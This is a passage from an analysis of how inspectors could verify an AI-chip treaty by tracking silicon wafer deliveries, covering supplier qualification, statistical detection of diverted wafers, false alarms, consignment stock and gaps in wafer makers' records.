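Shirakawa was therefore completely shut for 40 days, in which it would have made about a million wafers at full capacity. Shin-Etsu's other plants had a combined capacity of about 400,000 a month, so they could have replaced only about half of the lost output even if they had been idle, and they were presumably already busy. Fabs must have covered the rest from stocks or rival wafer makers, or gone without.

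Forty days is also far too short for an ordinary qualification, which takes at least five months for an advanced chip. A fab that needed replacement wafers in April 2011 had to get them from a plant it had already approved, unless it cut its tests short. This timing is the clearest reason to think fabs relied on existing approvals, but it is indirect evidence. Without public figures on how much of Shirakawa's business went to rivals such as SUMCO and Siltronic, we can't tell from the earthquake how easily customers moved from one company to another.

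SunEdison Semiconductor is the only wafer maker that directly credits existing approvals, in its account of moving 200 mm production out of Japan. Reports from the time make this example less impressive. According to Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan*, the plant made only a small volume of 200 mm wafers, and the company had already planned to move that work to Malaysia in the third quarter of 2011. Customers may well have qualified the other plants, or started to, because of that planned move. For its 300 mm wafers, the company repaired the Japanese plant and expected full production there by mid-May.

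Two other circumstances softened the shock. The earthquake also stopped Japanese chip factories, including some belonging to Renesas and Fujitsu, so demand for wafers fell along with supply. In addition, respondents in an earlier Singaporean merger inquiry, cited in CCCS's 2021 decision, said the market had generally had too many wafers from 2007 until about 2017. Other suppliers therefore probably had more spare capacity in 2011 than they would have had in a boom.

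Chip makers reacted by examining their existing suppliers. Wacker, then Siltronic's parent company, reports in *Awards and Prizes* that customers frequently inspected Siltronic's emergency planning in the years after the earthquake. In 2014, for example, Fujitsu reviewed how three Siltronic sites in Germany and Singapore would keep delivering in a crisis. Wacker reports this to advertise Siltronic's high scores, but it has little reason to invent the inspections.

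### When every supplier is full

A fab can switch to another qualified supplier only if that supplier has wafers to sell. Suppose a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month buys 60 percent of them from one company and 40 percent from another. To drop the first company, it would need the second to increase its deliveries from 12,000 wafers a month to 30,000. In a glut, the second company would gladly do so. In a shortage, it has already promised the extra wafers to other customers, so the fab can't switch even though it has all the approvals it needs.

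Several respondents told CCCS that fabs can't switch between qualified suppliers unless there is spare capacity, and that they expected a worldwide shortage, particularly of 300 mm wafers. Supply had been tight since a long glut ended in 2016 or 2017. The shortage soon came, and in February 2022 SUMCO announced that it had sold all the 300 mm wafers it could make through 2026.

The Japan Fair Trade Commission was less worried, finding in late 2021 that suppliers still had some spare capacity and were investing in more. Both descriptions could be right, because a market with 2 or 3 percent of its capacity free has room for one fab to adjust its orders, but not for several large customers to move at once.

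Wafer makers can't fix a shortage quickly, because new plants take years to build and customers then have to qualify them, as Siltronic's experience in Singapore showed. In a boom, therefore, the approved suppliers' existing plants are full and customers haven't yet qualified the new ones.

It is less clear that the AI boom of 2026 has blocked switching. According to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), worldwide shipments reached 3,756 million square inches in the third quarter, up from 3,313 million a year earlier. To increase shipments that much, wafer makers very likely had spare capacity at the start of that year. Some may remain, because the total is only slightly above the previous peak of 3,741 million in the third quarter of 2022, and large plants in Singapore, Texas and South Korea have opened since then. But the total covers every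 diameter, so the 300 mm wafers that AI chips need could be scarce while capacity for smaller ones sits idle.

Even a severe shortage would do little to stop a small covert programme. Shipments in that quarter were equal in area to about 11 million 300 mm wafers a month. The earlier estimate for a serious violation had an upper end of 1,600 wafers, before allowing for faulty chips and memory. That would be roughly one in 7,000 of a month's supply. A shortage can keep a large fab from leaving its main supplier, but a customer that needs a few hundred extra wafers can probably find them by paying more.

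### Contracts and minimum purchases

Contracts can also tie a fab to a supplier, though how tightly seems to vary with the market. In 2015, during the glut, SunEdison Semiconductor sold its wafers through purchase orders or agreements of a year or less. These agreements set prices and estimated quantities but generally didn't require a minimum purchase, so a customer could usually cut its orders sharply without breaking its contract.

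According to CCCS, long-term agreements were the most common way to buy wafers by 2021, after several years of tight supply, although customers also bought on the spot market. In a shortage, these agreements secure the chip maker's supply and let the wafer maker use the promised sales to justify a new plant. If the contract includes a minimum purchase, a fab that leaves early has to pay for wafers it doesn't want. While the contract runs, this may tie the fab to one supplier more tightly than qualification does.

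CCCS heard that fabs and wafer suppliers fairly commonly renegotiate long-term agreements when prices or required volumes change. A minimum purchase requirement discourages a fab from dropping its old supplier, but it doesn't prevent the fab from buying additional wafers from another one, as a state secretly expanding production would want to do.

### Tied to the list

The evidence suggests that fabs are tied to their lists of approved suppliers much more than to any one supplier. SunEdison Semiconductor's customers fit this pattern. Its ten largest in 2015, which included Samsung, TSMC, Intel and Micron, had all been buying from it for more than a decade. Few if any had to buy a minimum quantity, so nearly all could change how much they bought. This evidence is limited because any established company's largest customers tend to be long-standing ones, and the annual report doesn't show how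 each customer's orders rose and fell.

Like qualification, a preference for domestic suppliers slows changes to fabs' supplier lists. SunEdison Semiconductor believed that some competitors had an advantage in their home markets, where customers would pay extra for wafers from a domestic maker.

A fab may be unable to switch quietly to a wafer supplier it has never used, but it can quietly move thousands of wafers a month among the two, three or four suppliers it has already qualified, as part of ordinary bargaining over price. If treaty inspectors had the records of only one wafer maker, they couldn't tell whether a fall in orders meant that the fab was making fewer chips or had found a better price elsewhere.

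Each fab also decides how many suppliers to qualify. A state that expected to break a treaty in five years could have its fabs qualify extra suppliers now, while nobody had a reason to object. Any chip maker could cite the supply disruptions of 2011 or 2021 as an honest commercial reason for doing the same.

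## Would a sudden change of supplier be visible to inspectors?

A fab that wants wafers from a company it has never used normally tests them first, and this gives inspectors their best chance of noticing the change. The argument that they would notice has four premises:

1. A fab needs months of testing before it can use a new supplier's wafers.
2. The testing leaves traces, such as sample orders, trial lots and audit reports.
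3. Inspectors can see those traces.
4. Innocent changes of supplier are rare, or fabs can easily explain them.

If all four were true, a state that turned to a new supplier to make secret AI chips would reveal this to inspectors before it had any of the chips. Wasil and colleagues say a verification method should ideally provide warning that is early (before the cheating state gains any meaningful advantage) and reliable (inspectors are very likely to catch a violation).

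However, the argument applies only to a state that changes supplier, and a state can break the treaty without doing so. The table compares five ways a fab's wafer supply might change. Three happen at declared fabs and are usually innocent, while the other two involve supplying an undeclared fab.

| What happens | What someone could see | Who could see it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fab moves orders among its qualified suppliers | One supplier's deliveries fall and another's rise | The fab and both wafer makers | The same month, with no testing beforehand |
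| A fab adds a new supplier | Samples, trial lots, a plant audit | The fab and the new supplier, sometimes the fab's customers | Roughly five months to two years before large orders |
| A fab drops a foreign supplier for a domestic one | The same tests, then a fall in imports | The fab and the domestic supplier during the tests; the foreign supplier and customs officials afterwards | Before the switch for the companies doing the tests, after it for everyone else |
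| An undeclared fab opens its own account | A new customer with a new delivery address | The wafer maker | About three months or more before the first chips |
| An undeclared fab uses a declared fab's wafers | A slightly larger order from a familiar customer | Possibly nobody outside the state | After months of counting, if at all |

### Changes at declared fabs

A fab that moves orders among suppliers it has already qualified has no qualification tests to run, so there would be no test records to reveal the change. Inspectors with records from every supplier would still see the orders move. They would also see that the fab's total orders had barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that nothing is wrong.

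Price rises are a common reason for fabs to move orders to another supplier. *AI催热半导体硅片赛道 国产替代进程提速* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, reports that Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and GlobalWafers all announced increases on 10 May 2026, of 5 to 8 percent for ordinary 300 mm wafers and 18 to 22 percent for specialised wafers for AI chips. A fab that then ordered more from Siltronic or a Chinese company would have had an obvious commercial reason.

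The argument works better when a fab adds a new supplier, because a commercial fab tests the wafers for months and other companies may find out during the tests. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, has asked the companies whose chips it makes to agree to domestic wafers, according to Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*. China Economic Review's *Chinese semiconductor manufacturers upping local suppliers*, citing earlier Nikkei coverage, reports that SMIC also wants these customers to help screen and verify local suppliers. Many chip designers may therefore know about a qualification long before the first large delivery. However, they have no duty to tell an inspectorate, and a fab that made chips only for its own government would have no such customers.

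It is not rare for a fab to add a supplier. According to Nikkei Asia, Eswin, a wafer maker registered in Xi'an, has said that it already supplies Micron, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC, and that Samsung and SK Hynix are verifying its products. If so, six leading chip makers have recently tested wafers from one new supplier, or are still testing them.

The third kind of change, from a foreign supplier to a domestic one, is government policy in China. The government wants domestic companies to make more than 70 percent of the wafers that Chinese chip makers use in 2026. Sources told Nikkei Asia that the target has become an unspoken mandate to buy 300 mm wafers locally.

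The premise that innocent changes of supplier are rare is false in China, where fabs also have their own reasons to switch. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Chinese companies replacing imported chips with domestic ones as a hedge against new export controls. A fab could replace imported wafers for the same reason. Trade disputes can have a similar effect. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China imposed deposits of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical. A similar measure on wafers would give every Chinese fab an innocent reason to leave its Japanese suppliers at the same time.

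Besides risking a false alarm, each switch to a Chinese supplier takes wafers out of foreign makers' records. A Japanese supplier can report that a Chinese customer has left, but it doesn't know what the customer buys afterwards. Eswin alone now sells more than a million 300 mm wafers a month and is aiming for a capacity of 1.8 million, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026).

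Outsiders disagree about how much of China's wafer supply is domestic. Nikkei Asia cites an estimate by David Dai of Bernstein Research that Chinese companies met about half of the country's demand for 300 mm wafers in 2025. 王 puts the domestic share that year at 15 to 20 percent. The estimates may count different things (one might include test wafers, for example), but with a gap that wide, inspectors could infer very little about any single fab from national figures.

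The most advanced Chinese fabs are a partial exception for now, because some advanced chipmaking still needs foreign wafers, according to Nikkei Asia. Those fabs matter most to an AI treaty, so the foreign makers' records would still cover some of the most important deliveries. That coverage is the best reason to seek the records soon, since Chinese wafer makers are catching up.

A recent example gives a rough idea of how long a forced switch takes. In August 2026, Nexperia China, the Chinese arm of a Dutch chip maker, announced that it had rebuilt a domestic supply chain for 300 mm wafers after 330 days of disruption to its overseas supply, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). This fits the premise that switching suppliers takes months, even for a company with every reason to hurry. But the missing wafers probably already had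 circuits on them, so the company would have needed new chip factories as well as new silicon. Outsiders also know about the 330 days because Nexperia China held a press conference, and a state violating the treaty would not announce its switch.

### Wafers for an undeclared fab

Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting an undeclared fab if it opened its own account with a foreign wafer maker. Few companies run 300 mm fabs, so an unknown company asking for thousands of wafers would stand out, and the supplier would need a specification and a delivery address before shipping. The new account would be evidence even if the fab spent little time testing the wafers. An advanced wafer spends around three months in the fab, so a supplier that promptly reported the first order would give inspectors at least that much warning before the first wafers were finished. Barnett and colleagues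 also suggest watching for the construction of new fabs, which could reveal an undeclared fab even earlier.

The trade in chipmaking machines offers a partial precedent. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP on the companies that make these machines, found that some of their top customers were Chinese companies under US restrictions. Three Chinese firms that had become major customers were a particular security concern, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. So suppliers' sales figures can show that a little-known chip maker is growing quickly. However, the three firms had already attracted concern a year earlier, so the figures didn't reveal a fab that nobody knew about.

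A state hiding a fab is unlikely to give the fab's address to a Japanese wafer supplier. It would more probably buy through an intermediary or from a domestic wafer maker. A reporting rule could still be useful if it pushed the state towards a slower or riskier source, but inspectors would probably see few suspicious accounts.

The history of nuclear inspections is also discouraging. Baker notes that early inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no country where the agency's ordinary procedures were the main reason for the investigation, although almost all of these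 cases come from countries without the stronger inspection rules now available. A wafer maker's report of an unusual new customer would give inspectors another kind of tip.

The hardest case to detect is an undeclared fab that gets its wafers from a declared one. The declared fab orders a few more than it needs, or takes some from its stock, and passes them on. There is no new supplier to qualify, and the wafer maker sees only an existing customer ordering slightly more. Its sales staff might notice an order outside the annual plan. A sales manager at a Chinese wafer maker told 王 that the company had settled 2026 prices with its main customers by the end of 2025, and that customers wanting extra wafers at short notice might have to pay more. But if the extra wafers were in the plan from the start, the sales staff would have no reason to ask.

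Inspectors would do better to watch the declared fab itself. Baker suggests continuous monitoring at the exits of fabs to catch undeclared shipments of chips. The same monitoring could catch blank wafers leaving the fab, which would be suspicious because a fab buys blank wafers to use them. Inspectors without access to the site would have to rely on counting deliveries.

### An illustrative count

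The figures in this example are invented. A fab takes 50,000 wafers a month from three suppliers, which provide 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000. Each supplier's monthly shipments vary for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 8 percent, independently of the other two. The state then adds 3,000 wafers a month for hidden use.

The three standard deviations are 2,000, 1,200 and 800 wafers. To combine independent variations, one adds their squares and takes the square root:

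√(2,000² + 1,200² + 800²) ≈ 2,470 wafers

The 3,000 hidden wafers therefore amount to only 1.2 standard deviations, an excess that chance alone would produce in about one month out of nine. Over a year, the hidden wafers add up to 36,000, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of months, to roughly 8,500. The excess is then about 4.2 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

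By then the state could have made many chips. If each wafer holds about 60 large dies (a die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip) and half of them work, 3,000 wafers a month give 90,000 AI chips, or more than a million a year. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect that China's existing lithography machines could print millions of high-end dies in 2026, so the hidden output would be large even by national standards.

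Inspectors could act sooner if they accepted some false alarms. With a single test that wrongly flags an honest fab 5 percent of the time, they would have an 80 percent chance of catching this violation after a little over four months of deliveries. Each wafer spends about three months in the fab, so only about the first month of hidden chips would be finished by then. This head start is an advantage of counting wafers instead of finished chips.

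Inspectors would miss a smaller programme. Making 100,000 chips, the upper end of Baker's rough range for a serious violation, takes about 3,300 wafers at this yield. Spread over a year, those wafers would amount to 0.4 of a standard deviation.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors know how many wafers an honest fab would have taken. If their estimate of 50,000 wafers a month instead has a standard error of 5 percent, or 2,500 wafers, collecting more months of data doesn't help much, because the same error repeats every month. After a year, deliveries including the hidden wafers would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the estimate, and nine more years of data would barely change that.

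An error of 5 percent would be a good result in 2026. The hidden wafers raise the fab's purchases by 6 percent, while 王 reports that worldwide wafer shipments in the first quarter were 13.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Chinese chip makers are growing faster still. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) says they aim to go from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 in one to two years. If those are monthly figures, as capacity figures usually are, steady expansion over two years would add more than 3,000 wafers to monthly purchases each month, and the hidden programme would look like a few weeks of legitimate growth.

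The suppliers' shipments may not vary independently either, because a fab may order more from all three at once when demand for chips rises. If their shipments rose and fell together, the total would vary by 4,000 wafers a month, and a year of hidden use would be 2.6 standard deviations instead of 4.2. When the fab moves orders from one supplier to another, the changes cancel out, so the total is steadier than in the example. Inspectors therefore benefit from having figures from every supplier, even if each supplier's figures are noisy.

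Inspectors with access to the fab could avoid most of these problems. They could compare deliveries with the wafers that the fab has put into production, scrapped, used for testing or kept in stock, rather than with an average. Ordinary swings in shipments would then matter much less, because every delivered wafer should fall into one of those categories. If the inspectors could account for all but 2 percent of deliveries, or 1,000 wafers a month, a gap of 3,000 would stand out almost immediately. The fab could falsify its logs, but it could not hide wafers by under-reporting deliveries if an honest wafer maker supplied the delivery figures.

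Wasil and colleagues suggest a cruder check, in which inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it can make. This would reveal a claim that exceeds this maximum, but not 3,000 extra wafers in a fab with room to process them.

### Stockpiles, resale and rushed testing

A fab that already has the wafers it needs doesn't have to order any while it breaks the treaty. In the example, a year of hidden production takes 36,000 wafers, about three weeks of that fab's normal purchases. At roughly $100 each, they would cost $3.6 million. A large stock wouldn't necessarily be suspicious, because chip makers sometimes end up with too many wafers when demand falls. 王 mentions high inventories left over from the last downturn.

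The treaty could require every fab to declare its stock at the start, and inspectors could count it during the inventory audits that Scher and Thiergart propose, though they would miss wafers stored elsewhere. Wafer makers' sales figures from before the treaty, if they had kept them, might show that a fab had bought far more than it used. A stockpile also runs out, so a state that wanted to make chips for many years would eventually have to buy again. None of this helps much against a small programme, which could finish before its stock ran out.

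Resale is a problem because a wafer maker knows its own customer but may not know who eventually uses the wafers. Many AI chips have been diverted after their first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

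Wafers should be somewhat harder to resell than chips. Any data centre can use a finished AI chip, while a 300 mm wafer is useful only to a fab, and each fab wants its own specification. Inspectors could ask buyers to report resales and then check some of the deliveries. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks sales of defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Such checks would work best in countries that let inspectors in.

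A state can also shorten the testing of a new supplier's wafers if it is willing to accept a low yield. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report rumours of poor yields on China's large advanced chips and judge that the fabs would not be economically viable without subsidies. A government that is already paying for low yields may not insist on a year of trials to avoid a small further loss. Shorter trials would leave inspectors with fewer test records and less time to find them.

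A state that skips testing may make its wafer purchases easier to detect, because it needs more wafers if the yield falls. If the yield in the example fell from 50 to 25 percent, the fab would need 6,000 hidden wafers a month to make the same 90,000 chips. That is 2.4 standard deviations in a single month, and inspectors using the same 5 percent test would have an 80 percent chance of catching it after about one month instead of four. The effect is large only if the yield falls a lot. If untested wafers lowered the yield from 50 to 45 percent, the state would need just 11 percent more of them, which would barely improve the inspectors' chance of detecting the purchases.

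### Why most alarms would be false

Cheating is presumably rare and innocent changes of supplier are common, so most alarms would be false even with a good test. Suppose, again for illustration, that fabs make 80 innocent changes of supplier a year and that inspectors wrongly flag 5 percent of them. That gives four false alarms a year, or 40 in ten years. Suppose one other change in those ten years is part of a real violation, and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of flagging it. On average they would raise 0.8 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about 2 percent of their alarms would be real (0.8 ÷ 40.8).

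Even if inspectors were certain to detect a real violation, the share would rise to only 2.4 percent. If China's move to domestic wafers doubled the number of innocent changes, the share would fall to 1 percent.

Two percent would be far too low to justify accusing a government, but it may be acceptable if inspectors respond to each alarm only by asking for an explanation. Four alarms a year would then be a light workload, and an honest fab could answer with a qualification report or a supplier's letter announcing a price rise.

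Such requests have sometimes worked in nuclear inspections. Baker describes a case in which Syria told the IAEA that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Wafer makers' delivery records could expose a false explanation from a fab in the same way. States can also refuse to answer, as Syria and Iran did at times. Inspectors then need the right to visit the site. The IAEA's standard agreements allow special inspections, but the agency rarely makes them. In practice, inspectors are expected to have credible evidence of a violation first, and a change of supplier would not provide it.

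### What a second source would add

Suppose inspectors have a second source of evidence that also flags 80 percent of real violations and 5 percent of innocent changes, and its errors are independent of those in the wafer records. If inspectors act only when both sources raise an alarm, two of the 40 false alarms remain after ten years, along with an average of 0.64 true ones. About 24 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 2 percent.

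The second check lowers the chance of catching the violation from 80 to 64 percent. Inspectors could limit this loss by making the second check more thorough, because they would need it for only about four cases a year.

The improvement also depends heavily on the two sources being independent. Customs entries and a wafer maker's delivery records may both come from the same shipping papers, so a false address would make both wrong. A legitimate new production line raises both a fab's wafer orders and its electricity use. If the second source also wrongly flagged half of the wafer records' false alarms, 20 false alarms would remain, and only about 3 percent of the remaining alarms would be real.

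Koopmanschap and Barten likewise argue that combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting hidden data centres. Those data centres could be a second source of evidence, because secret chips have to run somewhere. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can generally find sites above that size if nobody is trying to hide them. If the chips in the example used as much power as H100s, each month's output would need about 90 megawatts. However, Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. This evidence would also come later than the wafer deliveries, after the state already had its chips.

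Employees could give an earlier warning. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. A technician can report seeing unopened boxes of wafers leave a fab, which delivery records would not show. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

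When a declared fab changes supplier, the best second check is probably a full account of the wafers inside the fab. An honest change of supplier doesn't affect what happens to the wafers there, so most innocent fabs should pass. Inspectors can't do this check at an undeclared fab, so they would have to combine suppliers' reports with signs of construction, satellite images and tips.

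## What do wafer makers' records show, and what do they miss?

To account for every wafer in a fab, inspectors need a count of the wafers delivered that doesn't come from the fab, and the wafer maker has one. The wafer maker also knows a lot more about the customer, because it makes each product to that customer's specification and hopes to keep selling it for years. But it knows little about what happens to the wafers after delivery or what the fab buys from other suppliers.

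### What a supplier knows about a customer

An order lists the product, quantity, price and delivery address. The quantity is somewhat higher than the number of wafers that will become chips, because it can include test wafers. Fabs also have some used wafers repolished and reuse them as reclaimed wafers.

A supplier's record of the product sold leads to its specification, from which an engineer can tell roughly what the wafer is for. Memory chips usually use polished wafers and processors use epitaxial ones, while Siltronic, for example, also makes low-resistance wafers for power electronics. A supplier could therefore help inspectors set aside the orders that have nothing to do with AI. Separating wafers for AI processors from those for phone processors is harder, but suppliers may be getting better at it. TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026) reports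 that high-end wafers for AI and high-performance computing were a separate category in the price rises of May 2026. If order books also list these wafers separately, a supplier can tell how many each fab bought. However, a fab that wanted to hide AI production could probably order a more ordinary wafer and accept a lower yield.

The delivery address matters most for finding an undeclared fab, though it may be the address of a warehouse or a freight company.

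Suppliers also know what their customers expect to buy. Siltronic uses customers' ordering behaviour as one of its early indicators of market direction. At the end of 2025, it held €516 million in customer prepayments, equal to 38 percent of that year's sales. Inspectors could compare forecasts and prepayments from before a treaty with later orders. A state that planned its violation early could inflate the forecasts, but it would have to start years ahead and, where it prepaid, commit money to them.

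A supplier's employees know some things that its records don't show. Siltronic assigns its important customers teams from sales, application technology, process technology, quality management and logistics. An engineer who regularly visits a fab may notice a new production line that no order mentions. SUMCO's Japanese securities report for 2025 describes regular credit checks on customers to limit the risk of not being paid. Such a check could expose a shell company with no business history, unless the shell company paid in advance.

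Quality records are the most detailed. A certificate gives the measurements for a batch, and makers commonly mark each 300 mm wafer with a laser-written code. A fab that complains about a bad batch normally has to identify the wafers and describe the fault. A complaint about yield is good evidence that the fab put those wafers into production, and it shows roughly when. Few other entries in a supplier's records show what happened to wafers after delivery, and complaints cover only the wafers that went wrong.

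### Consignment stock

A wafer maker may record a sale well after the wafers arrive at the fab. Under a consignment arrangement, the supplier keeps an agreed quantity of wafers at the fab, or in a warehouse the customer chooses, and still owns them. SunEdison Semiconductor sold to some customers this way, and it charged them and recorded the sale only when ownership passed.

Suppose a supplier ships 30,000 wafers to such a store in January, and the fab takes 10,000 in each of the next three months. The shipping log shows 30,000 wafers in January and none afterwards. The sales ledger shows none in January and then 10,000 a month. Both records are correct, but inspectors who used one supplier's shipping log and another's sales ledger would find surges and gaps in the fab's intake that never happened.

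SunEdison Semiconductor held $20.1 million of stock on consignment at the end of 2014 and $15.8 million a year later. If all of it had been 300 mm wafers valued at $100 each, the stock would have fallen from 201,000 wafers to 158,000. Customers would then have taken 43,000 more wafers during 2015 than the company shipped into consignment, and a count of shipments would have missed them. This is a rough estimate, because the company sold several sizes of wafer, and the value of the stock could also have fallen through lower costs, write-downs or the end of an arrangement with one customer. But 43,000 is more than the 36,000 wafers a year that the hypothetical fab diverted in the earlier statistical example. The error for a single fab would be smaller, because the 43,000 wafers are spread over all the company's consignment customers.

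Inspectors could correct for this if they had three figures:

wafers taken = opening stock + shipments − closing stock

Under consignment, the supplier knows first-hand what it has shipped, but it usually learns what the fab has taken from the fab itself or from the warehouse. That second figure is less independent, although it is closer to the date of use. The supplier can check it against shipments by counting the remaining stock, and has a financial reason to count carefully because it should have been paid for any missing wafer. Consignment therefore complicates the dates, but it gives an outside company both access to the fab's storeroom and a motive to check the stock. It doesn't prevent a fab from paying for a wafer and then misusing it.

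### What is already public

Investors want to know when a company depends on a few customers, so some information about wafer makers' customers is public. SunEdison Semiconductor gave unusually exact figures. In 2015 Samsung accounted for about 21 percent of its sales, TSMC for 14 percent and STMicroelectronics for 11 percent, and no other customer exceeded 10 percent. The company also named the rest of its ten largest customers.

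Siltronic names Intel, Samsung and TSMC as its three largest customers in 2025. The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show which buys the most. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2020* named five, the same three plus Infineon and SK Hynix. Readers can't tell whether those two now buy less or the company shortened its list. International accounting rules require a company to report the revenue from each customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of sales, but they let it withhold the customer's name.

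The only customer with its own sales figure in SUMCO's securities report is Sumitomo Corporation, a Japanese trading company, which accounted for 27.0 percent of SUMCO's sales in 2025, up from 24.8 percent the year before. Envalith, in a profile of SUMCO, describes Sumitomo as a channel to a group of chip makers and puts Taiwan's share of SUMCO's sales at about 37 percent. SUMCO says it doesn't publish order volumes because it doesn't make most of its products to order. It almost certainly knows which fabs receive the wafers sold through Sumitomo, because each fab has to qualify them. But its sales ledger may list Sumitomo as the buyer, so inspectors might also need the trading company's records.

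The rules for the other large makers also let them leave out some customer information. GlobalWafers is listed in Taiwan, where a company must report customers above 10 percent of sales but may replace a name with a code if a contract forbids disclosure. SK Siltron is unlisted, but South Korean accounting rules require companies to report their dealings with related companies, so its accounts should include a yearly total for sales to SK Hynix for as long as both belong to SK Group. Shin-Etsu also makes PVC plastic on a huge scale, so a wafer customer would have to be enormous to reach 10 percent of the group's sales.

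Even a precise revenue share isn't enough to work out how many wafers a customer bought, mainly because prices vary so much. According to TrendForce, the Chinese wafer maker Lion Microelectronics reported selling 515,500 epitaxial 300 mm wafers for 410 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 795 yuan each. Its other 300 mm sales came to about 608,800 polished wafers for 203 million yuan, or about 333 yuan each. At those prices, a customer that spent 10 million yuan could have received about 12,600 epitaxial wafers or 30,000 polished ones.

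Changes in revenue are no better as a guide. Siltronic sold slightly more wafer area in 2025, but its revenue fell by 4.7 percent, partly because the dollar weakened against the euro. TrendForce reports that shipments of 300 mm wafers by NSIG, another Chinese maker, rose by more than 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from them rose by a little over 60 percent.

The public figures are also yearly totals for whole companies, so inspectors couldn't use them to count the wafers entering one building. SunEdison Semiconductor's 21 percent covered every fab that Samsung and its related companies ran, in any country. Inspectors could still use such figures to check whether a confidential report was broadly plausible, for instance by adding up its customer lines and comparing the sum with published sales.

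### The quarter of the market outside the big five

Even complete records from all five large wafer makers would leave out a growing part of the market. Siltronic estimated that the five met roughly 90 percent of world demand in 2020 and roughly 75 percent in 2025, though the two figures may not be comparable.

Chinese makers account for much of that quarter. Xi'an Eswin, the largest Chinese maker, now sells a million 300 mm wafers each month. Each wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so three months' sales come to some 329 million square inches. That is equal to about 9 percent of world shipments in the second quarter, which SEMI put at 3,573 million square inches. Siltronic describes SEMI's statistics as based on the association's members, so the true world total may be higher and Eswin's share a little lower.

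The gap will probably widen. Eswin is still expanding, and TrendForce reports that TCL Zhonghuan plans a plant in Shenzhen to make 700,000 wafers a month, including test wafers, although construction will take five years.

Even if all five foreign makers reported every delivery to a Chinese fab, their records would therefore show only the minimum number of wafers China had received. To estimate the most chips China could have made, inspectors would also have to count all the wafers Chinese makers could have supplied.

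The resulting limit would be far too loose to help. Chinese chip makers hope to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and Eswin alone makes ten times that many blank wafers. It makes 1,600 wafers, the upper end of the earlier estimate for a serious violation, in a little more than an hour. A national count of blank wafers could not detect so few. China's supply of chip-making machines would also limit its output of AI chips long before its supply of silicon did.

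The foreign records could still give a useful upper limit on how many of the most advanced chips Chinese fabs make, as long as the fabs need foreign wafers to make them. But they need those wafers for quality and yield, so a government willing to waste silicon could replace some of them with domestic ones. Eswin's sales to Micron and TSMC also suggest that its wafers are good enough for demanding customers, at least for some products.

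A treaty could require Chinese wafer makers to report too, but their reports would be less independent because the state under inspection has authority over the companies and sometimes owns part of them. In June 2026, for example, NSIG and Shanghai Guosheng Group, a city-owned investment company, put 11.4 billion yuan into NSIG's wafer subsidiary, TrendForce reports. Shared ownership also occurs outside China. In 2020, a Samsung company held 22 percent of one of Siltronic's subsidiaries in Singapore.

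Published totals would offer a partial check on the Chinese reports. A wafer maker listed in Shanghai that hid a customer from inspectors would also have to leave that customer's wafers out of its published sales or assign them to someone else. How well this works depends on how precise the published figure is. Lion's sales for the first half of 2026 are public to the nearest hundred wafers. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *New Growth Drivers, Optimized Structure and Stronger Performance* (2026) gives Eswin's monthly capacity only as more than one million wafers. A company could easily hide 10,000 wafers a month in a figure that imprecise.

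### When one supplier does not report

The same problem arises at a single fab. Suppose the third supplier in the statistical example, which provides 10,000 of the fab's 50,000 wafers a month, refuses to report. Inspectors can then confirm only 40,000, because nobody besides the supplier and the fab can verify the rest.

To find the most the fab could have received, inspectors have to ask how many wafers the third supplier could have sent. Let its capacity be 125,000 wafers a month. This is a realistic size, since Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) lists the same capacity for one of SUMCO's subsidised production lines, due to start supplying in 2031. If other customers confirm that they take 100,000 of those wafers, up to 25,000 could have gone to this fab. The fab declared 10,000 of them, and the other 15,000 are the supplier's spare capacity. Without a report, inspectors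 have to add all of it:

40,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 = 65,000 wafers a month

| What inspectors know about the third supplier | Most the fab could have received in a month |
|---|---|
| Its deliveries to this fab | 50,000 |
| Its capacity and its sales to everyone else | 65,000 |
| Its capacity only | 165,000 |

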